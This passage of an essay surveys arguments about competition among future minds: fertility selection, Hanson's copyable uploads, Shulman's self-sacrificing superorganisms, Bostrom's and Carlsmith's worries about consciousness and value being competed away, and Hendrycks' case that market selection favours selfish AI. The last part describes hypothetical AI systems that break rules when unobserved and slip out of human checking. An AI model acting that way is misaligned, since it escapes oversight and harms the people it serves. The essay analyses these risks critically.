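
They also show that high-fertility groups are having fewer children. Across women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries, the number of children born by the age of 30 fell in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

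The measured link between the family sizes of parents and their children is also weak. *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* found it to be positive but usually small. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link halved in France between people born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s, although most studies of other rich countries had found it stable or rising.

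These are averages over whole populations, so they are weak evidence about a small, closed community that keeps most of its children. Arenberg and colleagues show that inheritance doesn't guarantee growth, but they accept that such a community could still arise and grow.

Hanson has come to doubt that selection will soon reverse the decline. He finds it suspicious that no such effect appeared during the decline of ancient Greece and Rome, or over the last few centuries of falling fertility. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, a reader replies that Rome's population as a whole seems to have been roughly steady, and that people had much less choice about having children before modern contraception, so their wishes mattered less. Another commenter, who co-wrote the 2018 forecast, writes that anyone who expects culture to keep birth rates low must explain how it can keep offsetting a genetic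 effect that builds up every generation.

### A growing minority in a shrinking world

Suppose that a group with 1% of the world's population grows by 3% a year, while everyone else declines by 0.5% a year. The rates differ by 3.5 percentage points, so the group would make up half the population after ln(99)/0.035, or about 131 years. Growth of 3% is high but not absurd, as another reader of Hanson's blog says the Amish double every 22 years, which is slightly faster. The world's population would fall from 8.2 billion to about 6.3 billion over the first 80 years or so and then start to rise, so a demographer looking only at the total would miss the group's growth for most of that time.

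If members leaving cut the group's growth to 1% a year, and the rest of the population still shrinks by 0.5%, the group reaches parity in about 306 years. This estimate favors the group because it doesn't add the people who leave to the rest of the population. If they join the rest and adopt its birth rate, the group levels off at about 43% of the total. The total still ends up growing by 1% a year, because the group keeps growing and more of its members keep joining the rest. A high-fertility group can therefore bring back population growth without becoming a majority.

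A group's share of the population can also rise while its numbers fall. If this group shrank by 0.2% a year, it would still catch up with the rest after about 1,530 years, but by then the world would have fewer than eight million people.

All of these calculations hold the rates constant for longer than any modern birth rate has stayed constant. I can easily believe that some group will outgrow its neighbours for a century, but I find it much harder to believe that it will do so for a thousand years while its members trade with, work for and watch those neighbours. Hanson can reply that his argument allows a million years for this to happen and needs only one group to succeed.

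### Costly practices that survive

Like small families, some other common practices seem to be a competitive disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. If they relaxed the rules, they could have more energy and fewer workers made ill by pollution. Some constitutions and many features of the world's religions have also lasted a long time without obviously being the most competitive option. Deliberate choices seem to have shaped history, at least over centuries.

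Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. One is that the rapid technological change now protecting such practices may end, which would give competition time to eliminate them.

The other reason is close to Hanson's. If people can extract only so much wealth from a fixed stock of resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth might then push it back down to subsistence, leaving people little to spend on anything but survival. This is far from certain for humans, because a stagnant economy makes people poorer only if the population keeps growing, and at today's birth rates it would shrink. The danger would be much greater for minds that could be copied like software, since adding one wouldn't require raising a child.

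## An economy of minds that can be copied

An upload is a working software copy of a particular human mind. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if engineers could make uploads before anyone could write software as capable as a person. The engineers wouldn't need to know how a brain thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding it. They would need a good model of the brain's small parts, such as cells and synapses, and a scan of how those parts connect in one person. The upload should then act as that person would. Anyone with a second computer could run a second copy, which would start out as a trained adult.

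### How copying lowers the wage

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she keeps agreeing until the wage for contract law has dropped to her minimum.

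Most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves on such terms, but wages would still fall if a few were willing and couldn't conspire to keep their pay high. The profession would end up larger, with many of its original members out of work and copies of one person holding a large share of the jobs.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of uploads, which he calls "ems", short for emulations. He expects that by the time ems of a thousand different people are competing for jobs, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of what it costs to rent and power the hardware an em runs on.

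An illustrative example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that each copy produces and earns $60,000 a year and costs $6,000 a year to run. The number of copies doubles every month, while total output doubles every year. After *t* months, output per mind is

60,000 × 2^(*t*/12) / 2^*t* = 60,000 × 2^(−11*t*/12) dollars a year.

| Months | Copies (start = 1) | Total output (start = 1) | Output per mind, per year |
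|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | $60,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.06 | $31,800 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.12 | $16,800 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.19 | $8,900 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.26 | $4,700 |

Output per mind falls to the running cost of $6,000 after about 3.6 months. After that, a new copy could no longer pay for its hardware, so the number of copies would grow only as fast as output. The economy would never reach the last row of the table unless somebody subsidised the extra copies.

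Hanson expects an economy of ems to grow much faster than in this example, doubling every month or so, because factories could turn out workers as quickly as machines. The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticised the book on Econlib (2016), would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. He expects zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow growth. But slower growth alone wouldn't keep wages up. If copies doubled only once a year and output once every twenty years, output per mind would still fall to the running cost in three and a half years. Bottlenecks would keep wages up only if they slowed copying at least as much as they slowed everything else.

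The same arithmetic explains Bostrom's warning that a welfare programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income, while allowing unlimited copying, would quickly go bankrupt. Suppose a government promises each mind $12,000 a year. Copying can then continue after wages fall to the running cost, because a new copy can live on the guaranteed income. After two and a half months, output per mind is down to $12,000, and the government would have to tax away everything the economy produces, which soon wouldn't be enough. If output doubled every two months instead of every year, the money would last a little over four and a half months.

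"Near subsistence" can also mean quite different lives. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, the blogger Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence. The copy in the example would have $3,000 a year to spare at 50% and $60 at 1%. If wages were four times the running cost, the top of Hanson's range, it would have $18,000.

### Whom the copy-makers would choose

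People who value life even when it is hard would accept the lowest wages, so Hanson expects their copies to fill most jobs at first. Investors could speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, since copies of such people would be most likely to repay a loan. They could also test drugs, or even torture, on many copies that start from the same state. Hanson doesn't recommend this, but thinks somebody would do it if it worked.

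They may not have to search hard. One commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that some egoists would agree to almost any terms for a copy because they wouldn't regard it as themselves. Such people probably exist already. Their consent is poor evidence that the copy will have a good life, since they won't have to live it themselves.

Over many rounds of copying, Hanson expects selection to favour whatever brings a lineage the highest long-term return on its money. People who are reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and eventually so would people who do it for the pleasure of having copies, because they would spend too much on it. Leisure would survive to the extent that it improved people's work enough to make up for the time it took. Raising children would rarely be worth the expense when a lineage could copy trained adults instead.

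Unlike a child, a copy starts with exactly the values of its original, so selection would work much faster than it does in human families. A copy's values could still drift as it aged.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson adds that ems would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic champions and heads of state. They would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, religious and married, and might work twelve hours a day. Their talents would earn them little extra, because an employer could copy the best worker as cheaply as the worst. Employers now economise on lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson infers that employers of ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

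Caplan doubts that the few people chosen for copying would be so recognisably human. He suggests that employers who can pick anyone would pick humble workaholics who have almost no personal life and never complain. He thinks this undermines most of the book's detail, because Hanson works it out by asking how ordinary people would behave.

### Copies that work as one body

Hanson's lawyer weighs each copy's prospects separately. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism and argues that it could get much more work out of the same hardware.

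People work far better when they are fresh than when they are tired or bored. A superorganism could save the state of a worker at its best, start a copy from that state whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the most successful and delete the rest. Its members would agree to be deleted, which copies that cared about their own survival would resist.

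Some people already hold views that might lead them to accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Even someone who thinks deletion is death might accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

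Loyalty would become much easier to secure. A group could test one copy's motives exhaustively, then run any number of others from the same saved state and replace them before experience changed their values. Ordinary selection would have little effect inside such a group, because no member would last long enough to pass on a change. Groups would still compete with each other, and Shulman expects that competition to be severe. If wages in the example have fallen to $6,000, a group that gets 10% more work from each machine can pay $6,600 to rent one. An independent copy that lives on its $6,000 wage can't match that, so it loses its hardware.

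Shulman also describes a war in which the attacker would destroy its enemy but lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. For people who care about their own lives, that is a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the loss as a temporary shortage of hardware that it could make up with captured hardware.

In his Overcoming Bias reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that strong loyalty is common in families and small teams but rare in nations because shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into a single mind. A group that keeps returning to one saved state would lose much of that learning. Property and contracts could also bring most of the gains without special loyalty. For example, a mind could agree before it is copied that the copy's life will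 end when the copy can no longer pay for its hardware.

The two agree more than this exchange suggests. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also expects temporary copies to do most of the work, and he calls those that last no more than a workday "spurs". He estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, and that ems would regard the end of a spur as something they had chosen not to remember. He expects ems to trust copies of the same person more than people now trust their families. Both therefore expect selection for minds that are not troubled by being ended. They disagree mainly about how large a loyal group could become, and Hanson's point about lost learning is a good reason to doubt that such a group would take over a varied economy.

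### Whether lives at subsistence would be good

Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist. They would be poor only in the sense that their wages barely covered their costs. They wouldn't have to go hungry, fall ill, live in dirt or fear a sudden death. They would have mentally challenging jobs and excellent entertainment, and they could retire comfortably once younger minds overtook them. Poverty would carry little shame because nearly everyone would be poor. Hanson adds that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. He compares preferring many poor copies to one rich self with giving up money and leisure to have children.

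The appeal to history doesn't reassure Caplan. He argues that parents who learned their child would earn a subsistence wage wouldn't feel better on hearing that most animals had lived on as little. He also asks why the owners of ems wouldn't use hunger, exhaustion and pain to make them work harder. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that they avoid it because free workers would quit. He thinks the fear of execution strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit.

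Another reason Hanson expects little slavery is that low wages would leave slave-owners almost nothing to gain. Owners would indeed save little on wages. If free copies earn only 1% more than they cost to run, an owner who pays only the running cost saves $60 a year on each. But Caplan worries that frightened workers might produce more, and an owner could profit from that however low wages were. Assadi similarly suggests that competition might give digital minds more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. Competition would favour whichever made them more productive.

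The ems' satisfaction would not settle the question either. If lenders choose people who value life however hard it is, their copies will say that they are glad to be alive in conditions that most people would hate. Some philosophers would reply that a life is good if the person living it is glad of it, whatever the reason. Even then, one has to decide how much the number of minds matters. The output that supports one mind at $60,000 a year could support ten at $6,000, and people who agree about how good each life is can still disagree about which world is better.

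Shulman gives a different reason for concern, which applies even if life at subsistence starts out well. A lineage with no surplus can't survive if it refuses changes that make its rivals more productive. If a change to the software raises output but risks causing madness or altering values, competition could force every lineage to adopt it, and later ems might not have the good lives that the first ones had.

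### Wages and ownership

People who own shares could grow richer even as wages fall. Hanson expected uploads to increase total wealth, and in his scenario humans start out owning all of it. Suppose that, in the example, a human who earned $60,000 a year also held $100,000 in shares that grew in line with output. Within four months, their work would be worth at most $6,000 a year, which is enough to run a copy but not to feed and house a human in most rich countries. By the end of the year, their shares would be worth $200,000. A neighbour without shares could not earn enough to live on, even though the economy had doubled in size.

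Hanson therefore advised people to spread their savings widely, and suggested that they might trade part of their future wages for other assets. In his later book, humans mostly live well on their investments, far from the ems' crowded cities. Caplan objects to Hanson calling these humans marginal, arguing that shareholders who own nearly everything are rich and ultimately in charge.

The humans would stay rich only as long as the ems respected their property. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom younger people could rob but don't, partly because the same laws and banks protect everyone's savings. Caplan replies that a typical em would live through thousands of years of its own time in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40% per human year, which implies about a hundred generations a year.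 Hanson suggests that the era of ems might last only a year or two in human time, but two years at Caplan's rate would still bring the risk to 63%.

The calculation depends heavily on the 0.5%, which Caplan chose only as an illustration, and on the assumption that the risk never falls. Caplan expects employers to choose ems too docile to rebel. Hanson thought the danger would be greatest if humans kept ems apart or treated them as slaves, since revolts are more common where groups live separately.

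### When machines can do all the work

The argument about wages doesn't depend on scanning brains, because firms can copy other kinds of AI just as easily as uploads. Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability. So far, though, no one has uploaded a human, and AI systems that aren't copied from anyone's brain already do a good deal of skilled work.

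The economist Pascual Restrepo studies this more general case. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or "compute". As compute grows, machines eventually take over at least part of all the work that growth depends on. With only one kind of worker, and no work that growth can do without, output in Restrepo's model becomes

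*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *αH*),

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the number of human workers, *α* is the compute needed to match one worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Hiring a worker saves *α* units of compute, so the wage is *Aα*.

That wage stays the same however large the economy grows. If human labour is equivalent to 100 units of compute and machines supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. If machines supply 9,900 units, workers earn the same amount, but it is 1% of the total. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10^18 operations a second and that compute could eventually reach 10^54. On those figures, eight billion people would receive less than one part in 10^26 of all income.

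Humans might keep some jobs, such as hospitality and live performance, because growth doesn't depend on these jobs and automating them would be expensive. But pay for this work still couldn't rise above the cost of automating it.

Hanson expects the share of income that goes to wages to rise, whereas in Restrepo's model it falls to zero. Much of this difference comes from who they count as workers. In Hanson's economy, an em receives a wage and spends most of it on hardware and power. Restrepo counts only humans as workers, so the same money appears as income for the owners of compute.

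They differ more seriously about the level of human wages. Restrepo proves that, under the model's assumptions, total human wages can't end up below their level before the machines arrived. If they did, some workers could raise total output by moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to, and in a perfectly competitive economy someone would already have taken advantage of that. The guarantee doesn't cover individual workers, and those whose last remaining task becomes automatable may take a sudden pay cut.

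It also doesn't hold if anything besides labour and compute is scarce. The workers in the separate zone would need land and energy, and AI firms could outbid them for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents combined would still rise. That rise would help workers who own land more than those who rent it.

The pessimistic and hopeful forecasts differ on whether a shortage of something besides labour and compute limits output. In the example of the copies, doubling the number of minds didn't double output, so something else must have been scarce, as land was for Malthus. In Restrepo's model, doubling labour and compute always doubles output. An economy that runs short of sites, power or raw materials would be closer to Hanson's.

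### Rules for copying and for property

Restrepo suggests sharing the gains through a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the income from it. Either could work well for humans, whose numbers grow slowly, but if copies could also claim a share, Bostrom's bankruptcy problem would return.

A government could keep the public bill from growing by giving each original person one share, which that person's copies would divide. If someone with a $12,000 share became twelve minds, each would get $1,000, which might not be enough to survive on. Alternatively, the law could require anyone who makes a copy to provide for it. At a 5% return, a deposit of $120,000 would pay the example's running cost indefinitely. This requirement would make copying much rarer, and any rule that keeps wages well above the running cost must do the same.

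Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, with the money going to people who would otherwise lose from the change. He noted that if every copy counts as a person, this taxes the poor to pay the relatively rich. Uploads would also need a legal right to refuse copying and some way to enforce it, because thieves who stole a single file could run millions of enslaved copies from it. Humans who live on their investments would need courts that uphold their claims against debtors who think much faster than they do.

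Employers would be tempted to cheat. If the law kept the wage at $60,000, an employer who secretly ran a thousand copies at $6,000 each would save $54 million a year, and if the workers were copies of the employer, they might never complain. Hanson thinks that limits on copying would require close surveillance and agreement between countries. Shulman suggests that superorganisms could help. Two rival states could send out joint inspection teams of copies loyal to each side, and reset the inspectors regularly so that they couldn't take military secrets home.

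## Could consciousness and leisure be competed away?

Most of Hanson's uploads are poor but glad to be alive. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes two ways competition among such minds could end worse. The minds might outsource so much of their thinking to specialised software that no conscious being is left, or they might stay conscious but never again do anything for its own sake.

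### Minds that outsource themselves

The outsourcing begins when engineers can separate one ability from an uploaded mind and connect it to another. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic and rents a module, which is software with that single skill. It then hires a module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and runs its life. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes others to conform. Some uploads prefer to keep doing everything themselves, but this costs more, so they gradually lose out.

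Bostrom worries that biological humans would be replaced by machines with no experiences and no welfare. He wouldn't mind the replacement itself. Most people think that a company has no feelings of its own and matters only because it serves people who do. If colonies of modules are like companies in this respect, and single modules are like pieces of computer code, the economy could be richer and more intricate than today's with nobody in it to benefit.

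Each step depends on an assumption:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Uploads rent abilities instead of keeping them | Engineers can separate an ability from the rest of a mind |
| Modules from different minds work together | A common standard works, or translation is cheap |
| Whole minds lose out | Human-like bundles of abilities are not the most efficient design |
| No conscious being is left | Neither the modules nor the colonies they form are conscious |

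Bostrom admits that human-like bundles of mental modules might be the most efficient design. A mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive module. Suppose an upload spends $500 a year running its own arithmetic module and could rent the same skill for $100. Renting saves money only if it costs less than $400 a year to translate problems for the outside module and check its answers. Economists give a similar reason why firms do some work themselves instead of hiring others to do it.

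But the human mind evolved under the limits of neurons. Nobody can copy part of a brain at will or send large amounts of data straight from one brain to another. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect the best design to resemble a human mind once those limits are gone.

A small piece of evidence favours bundles. *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015) describes simulated creatures that had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Creatures with highly integrated brains did better than those with modular ones, because they fitted more mechanisms into the same number of parts and connections. However, the modules were all inside a single small creature, and the creatures could not delegate tasks to outside specialists.

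### Work without play

Bostrom's other scenario needs fewer assumptions. It requires only that sport, jokes, sex, philosophy and friendship stop giving a competitive advantage, and minds could remain whole and conscious. The most successful workers might then spend all their time on drab, repetitive tasks that improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

The popularity of these activities today is only weak evidence that they still help people survive or reproduce. Human tastes have not adapted to modern conditions, so a taste can remain common long after it has stopped being useful. For example, anyone who wanted as many children as possible would donate to a sperm or egg bank as often as they could, but few people want to do this.

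The scenario also assumes that play does little to improve work, which could become true for uploads if employers restarted rested copies for each job, as Shulman suggests. Curiosity might survive longer than pleasures such as dancing, because a competitive economy would go on paying for scientific discovery, which Bostrom lists among the things people enjoy for their own sake.

Workers might even come to love the drudgery. Bostrom would still call their world impoverished, because so little of what gives life value would remain. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would object less.

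### Art and humour as costly signals

Animals and people may do many things that look wasteful because doing them advertises their qualities. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of its tail, so peahens can rely on the tail as a sign of health. Music, wit and expensive clothes may advertise intelligence, status or wealth in the same way. If future minds also needed to advertise such qualities, art and humour could survive because they demand so many resources.

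For example, suppose customers would pay a quick-witted mind $1,000 more than a slow one but can't tell the two apart. Writing a good comic poem takes the quick mind $300 worth of effort and the slow one $1,500 worth. Only the quick mind gains by writing one, so customers can trust the poem as a sign of quick wit.

One of Bostrom's three reasons not to count on this is that many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying themselves don't need. Displays meant for allies, customers and rivals would still remain.

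His next reason is that direct inspection may be cheaper. Lenders, for example, ask for bank statements instead of checking whether a borrower wears a Rolex. If an auditor could examine the quick mind and certify it for $20, the mind could give up poetry and save $280. Software should be easier to inspect than people, although enemies might struggle to find an auditor they both trust.

Finally, a display meant to signal wealth or toughness may be worthless in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and gangs show their toughness through violence. Burning a warehouse full of computers would signal wealth at least as well as commissioning a symphony, because the signal has to be expensive but doesn't have to be beautiful.

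### Whether an efficient mind needs consciousness

The outsourcing scenario is a disaster only if minds can function without being conscious, that is, without there being something it is like to be them. According to *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, consciousness could be an adaptation, an inseparable part of some other adaptation, or a useless by-product. An adaptation would last until somebody built a more efficient substitute. An inseparable part would last as long as the adaptation it belonged to. A by-product that used no resources might last too, but a redesign could remove it by accident, and losing it would not put a competitor at a disadvantage.

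*The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) reports that most biologists and philosophers who write about why consciousness evolved think it makes behaviour more flexible. It also points out that natural selection can act only on what affects behaviour. If consciousness evolved for a purpose, a creature without it should be unable to do something that a conscious creature can.

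Global workspace theory offers an account of what that something is. It holds that the brain contains many specialised modules, which work in parallel, and a shared workspace that takes in some of their information, processes it and sends it back out to them. Information is conscious while it is in the workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, list four jobs that consciousness does on this theory:

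1. It picks out the most important information.
2. It turns conflicting information into one coherent picture.
3. It brings several modules to bear on the same problem.
4. It catches mistakes.

For the last of these they cite a 1979 experiment by Langer and Imber, in which two groups did the same coding task. The experimenters called one group "Bosses" and the other "Assistants", and told the Assistants that they were bad at the task. Both groups did equally well while they had to think about it, but once it had become automatic the Assistants did worse, apparently because they could no longer check their performance against the false feedback.

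A shared workspace can also reduce the number of links modules need to communicate. Connecting each of 100 modules directly to every other would take 4,950 links, while connecting them all to one workspace would take only 100. Bostrom's colonies of modules might therefore need something like a workspace, and if the theory is right, a colony could be conscious even though none of its modules was. This is easier to imagine under the undemanding conditions for consciousness that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour, which they think some existing AI agents could meet with simple changes.

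Integrated information theory leads to the opposite conclusion. It holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, whatever task the system performs. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of a system's power over its own past and future states would be lost by cutting the system at its weakest point. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three systems, each with three on-off units, that behave identically and pass through equivalent sequences of states but have different causal structures. According to the theory, they therefore have different experiences, or none. The theory also implies that a digital computer could in principle do everything a conscious person does while experiencing nothing, or at least nothing like what a person experiences.

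*Consciousness* (2014) extends this to a computer that simulates a brain down to its synapses. It holds that the simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer. If that is right, uploads on ordinary computers would have lost human consciousness before they outsourced anything, even though they would still say they were glad to be alive.

Even on this theory, competition might sometimes favour conscious systems. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes Tononi and Koch's example of a small system with some integrated information and an equivalent system with none. Signals in the equivalent system travel only one way, and it needs more components. The simulated creatures that caught blocks showed a similar advantage for integration. But a firm cares about the total cost of a calculation, so it would buy ordinary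 chips if they were cheaper, whatever their Φ.

Experiments have not settled which theory is right. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of vision, yet respond to objects there. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whose work Fitch and colleagues summarise, studied a monkey called Helen who could still guide much of her behaviour by sight after surgeons removed her visual cortex. Quite skilled vision may therefore be possible without experience. Humphrey nonetheless thinks the purpose of experience is to make events matter to the individual.

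Competition might also preserve one kind of experience and eliminate another. In the same collection of papers, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich distinguishes sensory experience from feelings of good and bad, and argues that one could be an adaptation and the other a by-product. If only sensory experience survived, minds would see colours but never enjoy them. Brown and Birch suggest that good and bad feelings let an animal that is hungry, thirsty and in danger weigh its needs on a single scale. A programmer might get the same result with a number, and the two theories would imply different answers about whether that number could feel good or bad to the system using it.

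### A world of power-maximisers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, has asked what a world would contain after long selection for power alone. He calls agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible "locusts". In *Consciousness and Competition*, a Forethought podcast interview, he compares such competition to a company that gives its staff only the amount of holiday that makes them most productive. If the company could build digital workers that needed no holiday, it would give them none. Joy, beauty and consciousness could likewise disappear if they didn't help agents compete.

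A link between power and goodness in existing minds would offer limited protection, because engineers could build new kinds of minds without that link, just as they could build workers that were productive without rest. Suppose both traits followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.9. The most powerful of a million existing minds would typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in power and about 4.4 above average in goodness. That would be very reassuring, but only if every future competitor came from the same pool.

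Even so, Carlsmith thinks the usual picture of grey goo is too bleak. Real locusts and cancers are poor long-term competitors because they don't plan or build spaceships. The winners of a long contest would probably need great intelligence, deep knowledge of the universe and very complicated technology. They might also keep changing their strategies, which would make their world more like an ecosystem than a universe full of identical paperclips. Carlsmith takes little comfort in complex technology alone and cares more about what the minds in charge would be like.

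Carlsmith thinks consciousness has the best chance of surviving competition. It may come with any mind that understands its surroundings, keeps track of its own states and can reflect on itself, and competitive agents would need those abilities. But someone who copied human abilities might miss whatever makes humans conscious, just as someone who copied a bird's wings without understanding flight would probably build a machine that couldn't fly. Carlsmith replies that artificial minds have to solve many of the same problems as brains, though perhaps in different ways.

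Carlsmith is less hopeful about other goods. Pleasure might come from getting what one wants, in which case successful agents would have plenty of it, but he finds this harder to believe. He also questions the view that whatever works well is beautiful, as a gazelle is, because missiles aren't very beautiful and factories are only a little better. Cooperation is useful when the other side can return the favour or retaliate, so some friendliness might survive, but this gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak.

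The result could also be worse than an empty universe, if the most competitive systems depended on suffering or the winners never stopped fighting. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a world as they do about nature, which some find wonderful and others horrifying. He thinks that unchecked competition might turn out all right, but that the chance of a very bad result is too high to allow it.

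He now regrets the word "locust", because it labels agents with unusual values as pests before anyone has tried to bargain with them. In practice, agents would differ in how much they valued power or growth for its own sake.

### Those who would let the strongest win

Some writers welcome this process. As Carlsmith reads him, the British philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism is already moving toward the pursuit of power for its own sake. Land holds that a thinking mind will want to think more, and he values the growth of intelligence even if it leaves human tastes behind. His sympathisers can add that human values also came out of competition, and that trying to protect them forever may freeze them at an arbitrary point. Carlsmith also fears a frozen world. He notes that guilds and monopolies stagnate when they keep rivals out, and he expects that humanity's present morality needs much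 improvement.

The French priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had a gentler reason for optimism. He believed that evolution was carrying complexity, consciousness and love towards a common goal, which he called the Omega Point. If he was right, power and goodness would always go together, but his confidence rested heavily on religious faith.

Bostrom's example of a plague that kills every mammal shows that winning a competition doesn't make something valuable. He also notes that fitness depends on the surroundings, which include laws and other people's attitudes. A society that changes its laws to suit agents who enjoy life isn't rescuing the naturally unfit, because a lineage that thrives under one set of laws may fail under another. Carlsmith similarly doubts that competitors have a single ranking from weakest to strongest, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

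People can also be grateful for past competition without being committed to more of it. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith imagines small fish creating bigger fish, which then eat them. A middle-sized fish can be glad that this process produced middle-sized fish and still refuse to create a big one.

These replies refute the claim that the fittest deserve to win because they are the fittest, but they don't address Land's claim that intelligence is valuable in itself. That claim depends on whether knowledge has any value in a world where nobody experiences it. Bostrom would say it doesn't, because nobody would benefit.

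A more hopeful argument is that minds intelligent enough to win would discover what is truly good and pursue it. Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that moral truths exist and that knowing them gives a mind some motive to act on them. If acting on that motive were any competitive disadvantage, selection would still favour minds in which it was weaker. He compares this to an imaginary branch of mathematics in which false beliefs made people more powerful. Intelligent minds would tend to get mathematics right, but with enough selection the winners would be minds that got that branch wrong. If competition ended before the motive had disappeared, the winners might still act on what they knew.

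## AI systems shaped by markets and rivalry

Carlsmith's locusts are imaginary, but companies already compete to sell AI systems, and the systems that sell get copied. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this competition is a form of natural selection and will probably leave the most influential AI systems with no motive to cooperate with people. He thinks that even if some developers build AI systems that care about humans, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

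### Why selfish AI systems might spread

AI systems can easily meet the conditions for selection. They vary because banks, armies and students want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify earlier models, imitate rivals, and reuse data and designs even when they train a model from scratch. The systems that sell best are copied and imitated the most.

Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI writes its advertisements. At first people check its work, but after months without a mistake they stop, because checking is slow. Later they just tell it to run a campaign, and they give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that insist on checking everything fall behind. Some companies also tell their AI never to break the law, while others only tell it not to get caught. An AI with the looser instruction has all the options the other has, plus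 profitable crimes that are likely to go unnoticed.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. In this sense, a lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish, and an AI that takes over someone's job often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well. Because the definition is so broad that a popular and honest product can be selfish, evidence that selfish AI is spreading is not always evidence that deceitful AI is spreading.

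To show that selection doesn't depend on genes, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* · Δ*z*)] / average *w*.

Here *z* measures the trait in each system, *w* is the number of successors the system leaves, and Δ*z* is the difference in that trait between a system and its successors. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The term E(*w* · Δ*z*) covers changes in the trait during copying.

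Suppose that half of all AI assistants will break a rule when doing so is advantageous. Rule-keepers leave one successor each and rule-breakers leave 1.2. The covariance between rule-breaking and number of successors is 0.05, and the average number of successors is 1.1. If every successor behaves like its predecessor, the rule-breakers' share rises by 0.05/1.1 in one generation, from 50% to about 54.5%. With the same advantage, they could grow from 1% of the population to half in about 25 generations. That would take more than twelve years if a generation lasts six months, but about a day if it lasts an hour. Hendrycks expects AI systems that design their own successors could eventually fit several generations into a few minutes.

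Developers can counteract this by changing systems as they copy them. If they retrain a twelfth of the rule-breakers' successors to keep the rules, the rule-breakers' share stays at half. If they retrain more than a sixth, rule-breakers disappear, because each one leaves fewer successors of its own kind than a rule-keeper does.

### Domesticated or feral

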